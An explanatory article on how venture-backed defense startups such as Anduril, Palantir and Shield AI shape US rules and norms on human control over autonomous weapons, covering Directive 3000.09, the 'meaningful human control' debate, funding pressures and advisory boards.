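# How defense technology startups shape norms for autonomy in weapons

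## Autonomous weapons, human control and the firms in question

Defense technology startups are companies that grew on venture capital and mainly sell technology to armed forces. The best known are American (Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, Skydio and Saronic), and the most prominent European one is Helsing, in Germany. Since the late 2010s they have supplied drones, uncrewed boats and targeting software that rely on artificial intelligence. Their executives also argue, in public and before legislators, about how governments should buy such equipment and what limits should apply to it.

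Autonomy in weapons is the extent to which a machine finds, chooses and attacks targets without a person. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It is unclear whether companies that profit from autonomy have changed what governments and soldiers accept, or have sold their products amid a change that the war in Ukraine and rivalry with China would have brought anyway.

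### Three classes of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons by the human's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by the machine's sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The definitions are in the Department of Defense's reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but they may change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a rewrite of the directive, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The deadline was early September, but no new text had appeared publicly by early December.

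A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and home in at the end. A radar-guided air-to-air missile such as the AIM-120 is a typical example. The pilot picks an aircraft and fires, and the missile's own seeker steers it over the last stretch. The Pentagon classes "fire and forget" missiles like this one as semi-autonomous provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on.

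The operator may also select a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Without that limit, a drone sent to destroy anything resembling a T-72 would count as semi-autonomous because somebody had chosen the type. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 legal commentary, gives the example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon has not explained how tightly bound a group must be, so it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation.

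Once activated, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radar emitters, arguably meets this definition. Its crew knows that it will target a radar but does not choose which one. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that went into use in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. It can reportedly choose and strike targets while jamming cuts it off from any operator.

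An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also picks its own targets, but a person can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The usual example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that protects ships at close range. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, dates its first installation to 1980, aboard the USS Coral Sea. The Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire on a target by itself, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and then assess whether it has destroyed the target. Normally a sailor controls it directly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can follow.

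How much supervision remains in that mode is debatable. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to a British parliamentary committee, describes the gun as engaging missiles "without immediate human supervision" once the automatic mode is on. When a missile is seconds away, an operator may be able to intervene only by using an off switch.

The Pentagon classes supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, so "autonomous" covers both the Phalanx and a drone that nobody can recall. People tend to talk instead about a human "in the loop", who must approve each engagement, or "on the loop", who watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised autonomous weapons and "out of the loop" to unsupervised ones.

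The phrase "human in the loop" describes some weapons only loosely. A fire-and-forget missile, for example, has a human in the loop when it is fired but not afterward. Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary altogether because it suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack.

### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase was already in the earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The department deliberately left "appropriate" undefined in both versions. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

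People can also exercise judgment before a weapon begins operating on its own. In a briefing on autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a person who assesses the environment and decides to deploy such a weapon. Horowitz describes a future case in which a commander authorizes force and a pilot launches a missile, which then uses computer vision to search for a target. The missile is out of radio contact, so no one can overrule it after launch. Horowitz counts two human judgments, the commander's and the pilot's, and sees no difference in principle between this missile and today's, which have less capable seekers.

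Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. That description seems accurate. The requirement can stop a weapon only if an official is willing to call its level of judgment inappropriate, and the official has no fixed measure to cite.

Even sympathetic readers disagree about what the phrase requires. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) takes it to mean that people must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. The directive only partly supports this reading. Its definition of an autonomous weapon does not include an override, which is a feature of supervised autonomous weapons. But the directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended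 behavior. A designer who wanted to leave out a recall function and a reviewer who wanted one included could therefore both cite the directive.

The rival standard is "meaningful human control". *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), a background paper for United Nations talks, credits Article 36, a British nongovernmental organization, with coining the longer phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The last three words are important because they specify where humans must have control. Human Rights Watch (2016) explained that humans should control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack, and that control over the operation as a whole is not enough.

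Meaningful human control requires more than having a person operate the weapon. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, begin their list of its elements with predictable, reliable and transparent technology, since a person who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has little control over it, even if they press the button. Roff and Moyes (2021) list questions about the standard that negotiators would still have to settle, including whether the control applies to the technology or to the wider situation of its use, and how far engineers can program "human control" into the machine itself.

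American officials have consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control." According to Horowitz, they object because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. At UN talks in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute commentators report. More than 70 states backed a binding standard of meaningful human control or a close variant. On November 18, the Red Cross still urged states to preserve that standard in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Three days later, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments had left open whether any future measures would be binding.

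A hypothetical mission shows how the two standards differ. A commander sends twenty loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, to search a long valley for enemy radar vehicles over six hours. Under the American standard, the decision to launch could suffice if the weapon had tested well and the commander had good reason to think the valley was empty of civilians. Under meaningful human control, someone would have to ask whether this is one attack or twenty, and whether the commander knew enough at launch about what each drone would strike five hours later. If the mission were instead one drone searching a single airfield for ten minutes, both standards might well allow it. The gap between the standards widens as the duration, the search area and the number of weapons per person increase. Anduril markets its Altius drones as working in teams "under the command of a single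 human operator", an arrangement for which the gap is relatively wide.

Requiring a human to approve every target does not guarantee much judgment. In the first phase of the Gaza war, according to Lieber Institute commentators, Israeli operators were in the loop for each human target generated by a system called Lavender, but they often spent about twenty seconds on each one.

### The firms

Six companies recur in the debate over military autonomy.

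| Firm | Founded | Main product | Funding status | Valuation (date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | 2003 | Data-analysis and targeting software | Public since 2020 | Over $400 billion (end of 2025) |
| Anduril | 2017 | Lattice orchestration software; drones | Private, venture-backed | $30.5 billion (June 2025) |
| Shield AI | 2015 | Hivemind software for piloting aircraft; V-BAT drone | Private, venture-backed | $5.3 billion (March 2025) |
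| Skydio | 2014 | Small reconnaissance drones | Private, venture-backed | $2.2 billion (February 2023) |
| Saronic | 2022 | Uncrewed boats | Private, venture-backed | $4 billion (February 2025) |
| Helsing | 2021 | Military AI software; strike drones | Private, venture-backed | €12 billion (June 2025) |

The private valuations come from funding rounds that the companies announced or the press reported. All are more than a year old, so they give an idea of the firms' relative size but are a poor guide to their current value. Orchestration software, such as Anduril's Lattice, combines sensor data, proposes or assigns targets, and directs many weapons at once.

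Unlike the other firms here, Palantir is no longer a startup. Its shares have traded publicly since September 2020, and at the end of 2025 its market value was far above that of Lockheed Martin, one of the large established contractors. It is included because it grew with venture funding, three of Anduril's founders came from it, and its software runs much of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting effort. Its executives are also among the most outspoken on how the military should buy and use AI.

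The directive covers some of these firms' products and not others. It applies only to weapon systems and exempts unarmed platforms, so an unarmed Skydio drone that films a trench falls outside it. Much of Palantir's software might too, even where it proposes targets for a weapon elsewhere. A Helsing strike drone would clearly be covered if the US military bought it. Just Security's commentary raises the possibility that autonomy will reside more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon. If so, a policy built around the weapon would miss much of what these companies sell.

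### Norms, and how to tell who moved them

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct. Some norms are written into rules, while others consist of what soldiers, officials and suppliers treat as ordinary and what they feel they have to justify.

The words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive, and Horowitz says the drafters left them out on purpose. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told reporters that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and attributed the principle to the directive, as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz regards this sort of belief as a myth that holds back the fielding of useful weapons. He may be right about the text, but a belief that slows down procurement officers has some of the effect of a rule, so anyone who wants more autonomy has a reason to attack it.

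The Navy had operated the Phalanx gun for 32 years before the Pentagon had any written policy on autonomy. The current directive's extra round of senior review does not apply to supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The gun's surroundings also help explain its acceptance, since a warship in open water is unlikely to hit bystanders, as Defense One (2025) pointed out. If officials installed the same automatic mode beside a city airport and described it as more of what the Navy has always done, they would be stretching the norm without changing the directive.

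The word "appropriate" makes such stretching easy. Suppose an army starts with one operator who approves each strike by one drone. A few years later, one operator watches five drones and can veto their choices, and later the number rises to thirty. At each step, officials test the system, find it reliable, compare it with the previous step and record the level of human judgment as appropriate. The wording stays the same throughout, although the first reviewers might have objected to one operator watching thirty drones.

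Anduril's Altius drone shows that a weapon's classification can depend on how people operate it. The company has marketed the drone with an operator "on the loop", and it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each target, so Just Security's commentary concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one. Under the directive, a commander would need senior approval to use the same drone as an offensive autonomous weapon.

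Expectations about human control do not always change when weapons are used in new ways. A 2021 UN report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which its maker, STM, disputes. STM presumably thinks a reputation for making drones that choose their own targets would hurt the company, which suggests that people still expected humans to choose them.

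It is harder to show that a particular firm moved a norm. Companies ask for many things, governments adopt many things, and some will coincide by luck or because everyone wanted them. A claim of influence has to pass three steps:

1. Access: the firm was in the room, through a meeting, a board seat, testimony or a written submission.
2. Match: the text that the government adopted resembles what the firm requested.
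3. Cause: records show that the request changed the outcome, and rival explanations fail.

In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield Marine makes armed sea drones, and Pentagon policy requires new tests after every software change. In March, Larkfield's chief executive meets the officials who are revising the policy and leaves a memo asking them to exempt any change that touches less than 5 percent of the code. The new policy, published in October, contains exactly that exemption. The meeting appears in the officials' calendars, which establishes access. The match between the memo and the policy is also strong, because 5 percent is an odd and specific number. If the new policy had only promised "faster testing", the match would have been weak evidence of influence, because half the industry asks for that.

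Then a researcher obtains the drafts. The February draft has no exemption, but the April draft has one, with a margin note citing Larkfield's memo, which suggests that the memo led to the change. However, the files also contain a Navy letter from the previous year proposing the same 5 percent, and Larkfield's memo took the figure from that letter. The Navy is now the better explanation for the exemption, and Larkfield may, at most, have helped promote the idea. If the Navy had instead opposed the exemption, and the drafters had overruled it a week after the March meeting, Larkfield's influence would be hard to dispute.

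A claim that fails at the third step is unproven but may still be true. Lobbying leaves few records, and a company can also win by keeping a sentence out of a rule, which leaves no adopted text to compare. Access is the easiest step to show but the weakest evidence of influence, because generals, rival firms and campaigners get meetings too.

For norms that exist in practice, the same steps need different evidence. Access means that a force has bought the product and uses it. Match means that the force's procedures follow the product's default settings, such as the number of drones one operator supervises. Cause means that the force would have worked differently with another supplier's equipment. The war in Ukraine is a serious rival explanation, because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot regardless of who built the drone. Horowitz gives jamming as a reason why militaries need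 AI-enabled weapons.

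## How venture funding shapes what the firms need from government

Companies such as Anduril and Shield AI develop military products with investors' money, often before any government has ordered them. This puts them under time pressure that older weapons makers mostly avoid, and gives them their own reasons to care how quickly officials buy, test and approve a weapon. Some of these are also reasons to support stricter limits on autonomy.

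### Building before the order

A venture capital fund raises money from pension funds, insurers, foundations and wealthy individuals and invests it in a set of young companies. Its managers have about ten years to return the money with a large profit. Most of the companies fail or stay small, so a few have to repay the whole fund, sometimes by growing fifty- or a hundredfold. Elke Schwarz's *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025) cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns. A company that will reliably double in value over ten years is therefore a poor investment for the fund, however useful its product is.

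Investors fund startups in rounds, usually 12 to 18 months apart, and expect the company to be worth more each time. They cash out when a larger company buys the startup or the startup goes public. Acquisitions pay poorly in defense. Schwarz quotes an industry estimate that a sale brings a multiple of 10 or 15 in fast-growing software but normally 1 or 2 in defense, partly because a prime contractor's share price falls if it pays a higher multiple than its own. A defense startup therefore has to grow big enough to go public, as Palantir did in 2020. Anduril has openly discussed doing the same, according to The Washington Times (2026).

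The Pentagon is nearly the only customer for American weapons, since foreign sales need the US government's permission. If the Pentagon refuses a product, or insists that a person approve every target, the seller has few other buyers.

Prime contractors are funded differently from venture-backed startups. For a major weapon, the Pentagon writes a specification, picks a company and pays for development as the work goes on, often by reimbursing costs and adding a fee. The contractor can keep paying its engineers while officials deliberate, and revenue from other programs sustains the company. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) puts Lockheed Martin's contracting revenue at $76 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with $912 million in defense revenue for Anduril and $903 million for Palantir.

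Who pays for development affects who first decides how much a weapon does by itself. A government specification can state at the outset what the operator must be able to approve or stop. When investors pay, the company makes that choice, and officials may first see it in a finished product. The contrast is not absolute, because primes pay for some research themselves and startups take government research contracts.

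### What a delay costs

If a company's investors require a return of 30 percent a year, a sale expected to bring in $100 million in three years has a present value of about $45.5 million ($100 million ÷ 1.3³). A two-year delay reduces that to about $26.9 million, a loss of about 41 percent. The percentage is the same for a sale of any size, because two extra years always divide the value by 1.3², or 1.69. For an established contractor whose investors require 10 percent, the same delay reduces the value by about 17 percent.

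For a small company, running out of cash during a six-month review is a greater danger than the loss in present value, which is only about 12 percent by this calculation.

Suppose a company has $36 million and spends $2 million a month, so its cash will last 18 months. Its managers expect a production contract in month 9 and plan to use it to attract new investors, which they expect to take six months. Then officials order a six-month review, which delays the contract to month 15 even if the reviewers ask for no changes to the weapon. The company spends $12 million during the review, a third of its original cash, and has $6 million left when it ends. If investors refuse to start talks until the contract is signed, the new money arrives in month 21, three months after the company runs out of cash.

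Defense companies call the gap between a successful prototype and steady production money the valley of death. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, told Garfinkle (2026), in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, that a company can be spending millions of dollars a month and still have no production contracts. Even large startups can be stuck there. In July 2026, Garfinkle counted Shield AI among the firms that had military contracts but no program of record, a program with its own continuing line in the defense budget.

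The military usually moves too slowly for venture investors. Schwarz quotes two founders of the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, who recalled that most of the Pentagon took 18 to 24 months to finalize a contract. A startup would normally have to raise money at least once in that time.

*Mobilize the Modern Defense Industrial Base* (Raymond and Berkenstock, 2026) argues that young companies need contingent contracts more than research money, because future revenue persuades investors to fund the next round. Under such a contract, the government commits to buy a product if it meets agreed conditions. An official could include a test of operator control among those conditions, which would give the company a strong financial reason to pass it.

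Most of the delay in these accounts comes from budgets and contracting, and little comes from reviews of autonomy. The funding model therefore explains a campaign for faster purchasing better than one against Directive 3000.09. A company in a hurry might even keep a person approving each target, since a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the directive's extra senior review.

### How much money, and in what

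Estimates of the investment in 2025 differ more than fourfold, mainly because analysts disagree about which companies count as defense companies. Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026) reports the largest estimate, from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, and a much lower one from its competitor CB Insights. S&P Global (2026) gives a lower figure still. The Silicon Valley Defense Group's *2025 NatSec100* (2025) instead reports the money that a hundred chosen companies have raised over their lifetimes.

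| Count | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, in Defense News | $49.1 billion in 2025, up from $27.2 billion | Venture deals, including dual-use companies whose main markets are civilian |
| CB Insights, in Defense News | $17.9 billion in 2025, up from $7.3 billion | Equity funding under its own classification, also with dual-use companies |
| S&P Global | $10.63 billion in 2025, up from $4.88 billion | Private equity and venture investment in aerospace and defense companies |
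| Silicon Valley Defense Group | $70.1 billion raised to date by mid-2025 | 100 private companies ranked by momentum, including SpaceX but not Palantir |

PitchBook later raised its 2025 figure slightly, to $49.9 billion, according to White & Case's *Boots off the ground*. For the first quarter of 2026, PitchBook counted a record $19.8 billion across 262 deals, Garfinkle reports.

None of these totals measures investment in autonomous weapons alone. The 2026 edition of the NatSec100 ranks OpenAI twelfth, according to The Information, a technology news site, and also covers nuclear batteries and lunar rovers. Investment grew by every count, but the $49 billion total is far more than went into autonomous weapons.

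The Silicon Valley Defense Group, a nonprofit that promotes ties between startups and the Pentagon, compared the $70.1 billion with $28.6 billion in federal awards to the same companies. It said the gap must close and urged the Pentagon to "pick winners" by giving them large programs of record and more fixed-price contracts. In an earlier edition of its report, the group more bluntly accused the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies of offering "lip service and door prizes but no sustained commitments", as quoted in Defense Daily's *Lots Of Capital, Not So Much Federal Contracts For National Security Startups*.

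The comparison between private investment and Pentagon spending has two weaknesses. The $70.1 billion is what investors chose to risk, which doesn't show how much the military needs. SpaceX also accounts for more than half of the $4.1 billion the Pentagon spent on the listed companies in 2024. Without SpaceX, the total was $1.95 billion.

Government purchases are growing from this low base. Federal obligations to the companies on the 2026 list rose 22 percent to $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) quotes a blog that put the companies' share at 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's contract obligations, while The Information describes it as 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's whole budget. The Information's description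 fits better, since $4.3 billion is about half a percent of the budget at the time, which was nearly $900 billion.

Investors are paying for a much larger share than that. Garfinkle reports that by July 2026 they valued Anduril at $61 billion, Shield AI at $12.7 billion and Saronic at $9.25 billion, each at least twice its 2025 valuation. Anduril's valuation is about 67 times its 2025 defense revenue as Toh and Ayoub count it, although the company also sells to other customers, such as the US border authorities. Pipeline Road (2026) roughly estimates that venture-backed defense companies, excluding SpaceX, were worth about $130 billion at the end of 2025, which would imply potential revenue of $25 billion to $30 billion a year.

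Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, agreed in June 2026 that there was "a bit of a bubble" and warned other founders that a high valuation raises expectations of what they can deliver. Stephens expects few companies to succeed. If they are right, many companies will need the Pentagon to change how it buys within a few years, and some will fail even if it does.

### Reasons to loosen the rules, and to tighten them

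Any step between a working prototype and a production order is harder on a venture-backed startup than on a prime contractor. So the startup's managers have reason to resist reviews in general, including a review of how a weapon selects its targets.

Venture-funded firms also need very large orders, and the number of human operators can limit those. A brigade with 100 trained drone operators, for example, can use only 100 drones at a time if each operator must direct one drone and approve its strikes. If each may supervise twenty, the brigade can use 2,000, and the software that makes this possible becomes the most valuable thing a company selling such drones offers. A rule requiring close attention to each target would take away much of that company's market, but would only be a nuisance to a shipbuilder. The effect also depends on the product. Shield AI's Hivemind flies aircraft, and a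 drone that can navigate through jamming is worth buying even if a person must approve every shot.

Concern for reputation, however, can give careful firms some reason to want rules that bind careless ones. If one manufacturer's drone attacked a wedding, its competitors could lose engineers and customers too. Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven in 2018, and Garfinkle recalls that headlines once called Anduril the most controversial startup in technology.

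This restraint has probably weakened. Jason Saltzman, head of insights at CB Insights, told Defense News that mainstream venture investors had dropped their ethical objections and now described defense investment as support for democratic values. The number of firms investing in the sector rose 41 percent in 2025. An engineer who objects to weapons is unlikely to apply to Anduril, so a staff revolt is a smaller threat there than it was at Google.

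Liability also gives companies a reason to want detailed rules. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain lawsuits over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company that designs a weapon on its own initiative starts without a government specification. If officials later approve a precise standard for target selection and operator control, the company has a better defense in court than if officials merely accept the weapon as "appropriate".

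A company that hopes to export to states that favor meaningful human control also needs a product their lawyers can accept. Building for a single international standard would be cheaper than building for a dozen national ones. But the company could instead add a setting that requires human approval for each target and turn it on only for customers that require it. It would then have no particular reason to support an international rule requiring such approval.

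Strict rules can also keep competitors out. Anduril raised $5 billion in May 2026, The Washington Times reported. If a new standard required trials costing $20 million, they would consume 0.4 percent of that round, but more than half the cash of the illustrative company with $36 million. The leaders have many competitors. An officer of the Silicon Valley Defense Group told Axios that the number of companies eligible for its list had grown from around 300 to 1,200 in four years.

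The balance of these incentives probably shifts as a company grows. Before its first big order, speed matters most. Once it has orders and a reputation to protect, it has more to gain from requirements that smaller firms cannot meet. At either stage, its managers may ask for clear rules, because investors can plan around a six-month review with published criteria far more easily than around an undefined term. A company's request for clear rules is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants more human control or less.

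### Whether venture capital changes military norms

Schwarz, who teaches at Queen Mary University of London, argues that venture capital changes how armed forces think about war. In her account, investors need a market that moves quickly because their funds run for ten years. The military moved too slowly, so they set out to change it. They and their companies lobby, go to court, and promote the idea that the established contractors are obsolete and that war with China may be near. Officials then come to value speed and scale and to tolerate failure. Schwarz objects that this attitude suits a venture portfolio, where most investments can fail, but that in war other people suffer the consequences.

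The court cases are her best evidence that the firms' demands changed what the government did, though the change was in purchasing. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 over launch contracts awarded without competition and dropped the case when the Air Force opened the bidding. Palantir sued the Army in 2016, arguing that the terms of an intelligence software contract shut it out. The judge agreed, and Palantir later won the work, worth $823 million. When Palantir went public in 2020, it told investors that this victory was transforming federal procurement.

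To argue that venture capital has influenced military thinking, Schwarz mostly cites similarities between the two. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said at an event held by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", with an exception for the law and the Constitution. A 2022 Pentagon guidebook on prototyping recommends failing fast and cheaply. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, urged officials in 2024 to "embrace risk-taking". Schwarz also cites Replicator, which Hicks announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. That timetable suits venture investors, and companies like Anduril make such systems.

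Two months before that announcement, 13 investors and companies, including Anduril and Palantir, sent the defense secretary an open letter. Its four recommendations, as Schwarz lists them, concerned modernizing the department, aligning capital markets with the department's goals, attracting technology companies, and a fund to carry proven products across the valley of death. These match a program to buy thousands of drones loosely at best, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter led to the program.

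Officials were also impatient before these companies existed. On September 10, 2001, Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, complained that burdensome regulations drove businesses away from the Pentagon, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Palantir was founded two years later, in 2003. Today officials and the industry can be hard to tell apart. The same article quotes Michael Dodd, a Pentagon official who is also a venture capital adviser, assuring companies that "the Department's checkbook is open" if they move quickly from concept to combat.

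Competition with China and the war in Ukraine are the obvious alternative explanations for Replicator. Schwarz would answer that investors have inflated the Chinese threat, and she notes that a 2021 report by a commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief and a defense investor, mentions China 604 times. She may be right, but if fear of China itself counts as a product of venture influence, it is hard to say what evidence could count against her argument.

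Her claims about consequences are more cautious than her thesis suggests. She writes that venture influence may make armed forces more willing to accept flawed AI products, but grants that defense might benefit from an overhaul and that some autonomy could bring an advantage in combat. None of her main examples shows a change in how much judgment a person must exercise before a weapon fires. She makes a fair case that the Pentagon has adopted a startup's attitude to risk, but leaves open whether that attitude now affects decisions to attack.

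Defenders of the venture model reply that it moves risk from taxpayers to investors. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Army gave Microsoft a contract in 2018 worth up to $22 billion to develop a headset for soldiers, but the work produced no effective prototype. If Microsoft's shareholders had paid for the attempt, the public would have lost much less. Fixed prices also reduce the risk to taxpayers, because the company absorbs any overrun. Of the contracts that the Silicon Valley Defense Group examined in 2025, 92 percent had fixed prices.

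The reply is right about much of the development money but less so about the public's total exposure. PitchBook's *Who's Funding Defense Tech?* (2026) calls government programs part of the sector's capital and lists $984 million in lending authority at one Pentagon office. In-Q-Tel, a venture firm the CIA created, backed 33 of the hundred companies on the 2026 list, more than any other investor Axios names. Taxpayers may also pay later through higher prices. Federal law exempts nontraditional contractors from certifying their cost data, Toh and Ayoub note, so officials can find it hard to tell whether a sole supplier is overcharging them.

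Investors can take over only the financial risk. They can't take over the risk to civilians, such as a farmer who may die if a drone's software mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher.

Schwarz and her critics can both be right about venture funding, because the transfer of risk creates the pressure she describes. A contractor whose costs the Pentagon reimburses can wait while officials examine its targeting software, but a startup spending its investors' last few million has a strong incentive to tell them the examination is unnecessary.

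## Commissions, advisory boards, government jobs and lobbying

Companies that need quick decisions from the Pentagon have good reason to seek advisory roles there. Technology executives have sat on several panels that advised the US government on military AI. Until 2021 they came mainly from large companies such as Google and Microsoft. Defense startups and their investors gained seats later, and so far their advice has had little visible effect on the rules on autonomy.

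### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

In 2016, Defense Secretary Ash Carter created the Defense Innovation Board and chose Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, as its chair. ExecutiveGov (2016), a trade publication, listed the jobs of the board's 15 members, none of whom came from a defense startup. Five came from large technology companies, including Schmidt, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, and four came from universities or research institutes. The rest included a retired admiral, an executive of the aerospace contractor United Technologies and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson.

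In 2018 Carter's successor, James Mattis, asked the board to propose ethical principles for military AI, as Klare recounts in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019). Google employees had protested the company's work on Project Maven that year. One aim of the principles was to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019).

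The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months developing its AI principles. It consulted more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments and tested the principles against realistic scenarios, according to its *AI Principles*. On October 31, 2019, the 12 participating members unanimously approved five principles. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) show that most of the debate concerned the "off switch question".

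The Pentagon adopted all five principles in February 2020 but changed some of the wording, as a comparison with its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* shows.

| Principle | Board's proposal (October 2019) | Pentagon's text (February 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings remain responsible for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | Personnel remain responsible for "development, deployment, and use" |
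| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "Minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the technology | "Relevant personnel" understand the technology |
| Reliable | Test for "safety, security, and robustness" | Test for "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "Human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that misbehave | "Ability to disengage or deactivate" systems that misbehave |

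Dropping "outcomes" matters most for weapons. An officer who launches a drone is responsible for using it under either text, but only the board's version explicitly covers what the drone then does. The laws of war still apply, so the officer doesn't escape liability.

Neither version requires that a person be able to recall a weapon. A drone that had lost radio contact would satisfy the board's wording if its software shut it down when it strayed from its search area, because that wording allows automated deactivation. The Pentagon's text doesn't specify who or what must deactivate the weapon, so the drone would probably satisfy it too.

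These principles are the clearest case of influence by any of the advisory bodies. Mattis had asked the board for advice, and the principles closely match what it recommended. There is also good evidence of cause, because Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, thanked the board for recommendations "that led to the adoption" of the principles. The Pentagon would probably have adopted some principles anyway, since its 2018 AI strategy had promised them, but most of the wording came from the board.

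The board's phrase most relevant to autonomy, "appropriate levels of judgment," closely follows the 2012 wording of Directive 3000.09. The board extended the idea from weapons to all military AI, which matters because the directive may not cover software that only proposes targets.

These principles are some evidence against the view that industry uses such boards to loosen limits. The Pentagon wrote them into its 2023 directive. The board's twelve further recommendations included better testing, reliability benchmarks and a risk scheme with more scrutiny for immature or dangerous uses.

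A skeptic could reply that the principles place little burden on technology companies. They rule out no particular weapon, and they may have made military contracts easier to defend to a worried workforce. Both accounts may be right, since a company can want both a clean reputation and a real limit. *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), a commentary from the think tank CNAS, describes the principles as a milestone worth celebrating, but one that would need strong leadership and more technical expertise to have an effect.

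According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, Schmidt also said the board had "a little bit of a role" in suggesting and promoting the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office that would coordinate this work.

### The AI commission's case against a ban

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it until its work ended in 2021. Congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners and cabinet secretaries chose the other three, according to NSCAI's membership list. Again, none of them ran a defense startup. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* shows that five, including Schmidt, came from large technology companies, five came from universities or research institutes, and three were former officials. The other two, Gilman Louie and Christopher Darby, were venture investors who had each run In-Q-Tel, the CIA's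 venture firm.

Four commissioners held senior posts at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In 2022 the four companies won a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub. They were the obvious American bidders, so the overlap is weak evidence that the commission helped them. But it shows that the companies with the most to gain from the commission's advice mostly sold computing, and sold weapons only indirectly.

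In its 2019 interim report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) warned that debates over ethics and human control should not "paralyze AI development" (Breaking Defense, 2019). The 2021 final report is more careful. Its chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts autonomous weapons provided that a human commander or operator authorizes their use and that they are properly designed and tested.

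The commission argued that once a person has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete the remaining steps by itself. How many steps it may take depends on how uncertain its behavior is, how serious the threat is and how much time is available. A weapon that operates for a long period in a city may need more frequent authorization than one underwater or in space, where there are fewer people and unexpected events are less common.

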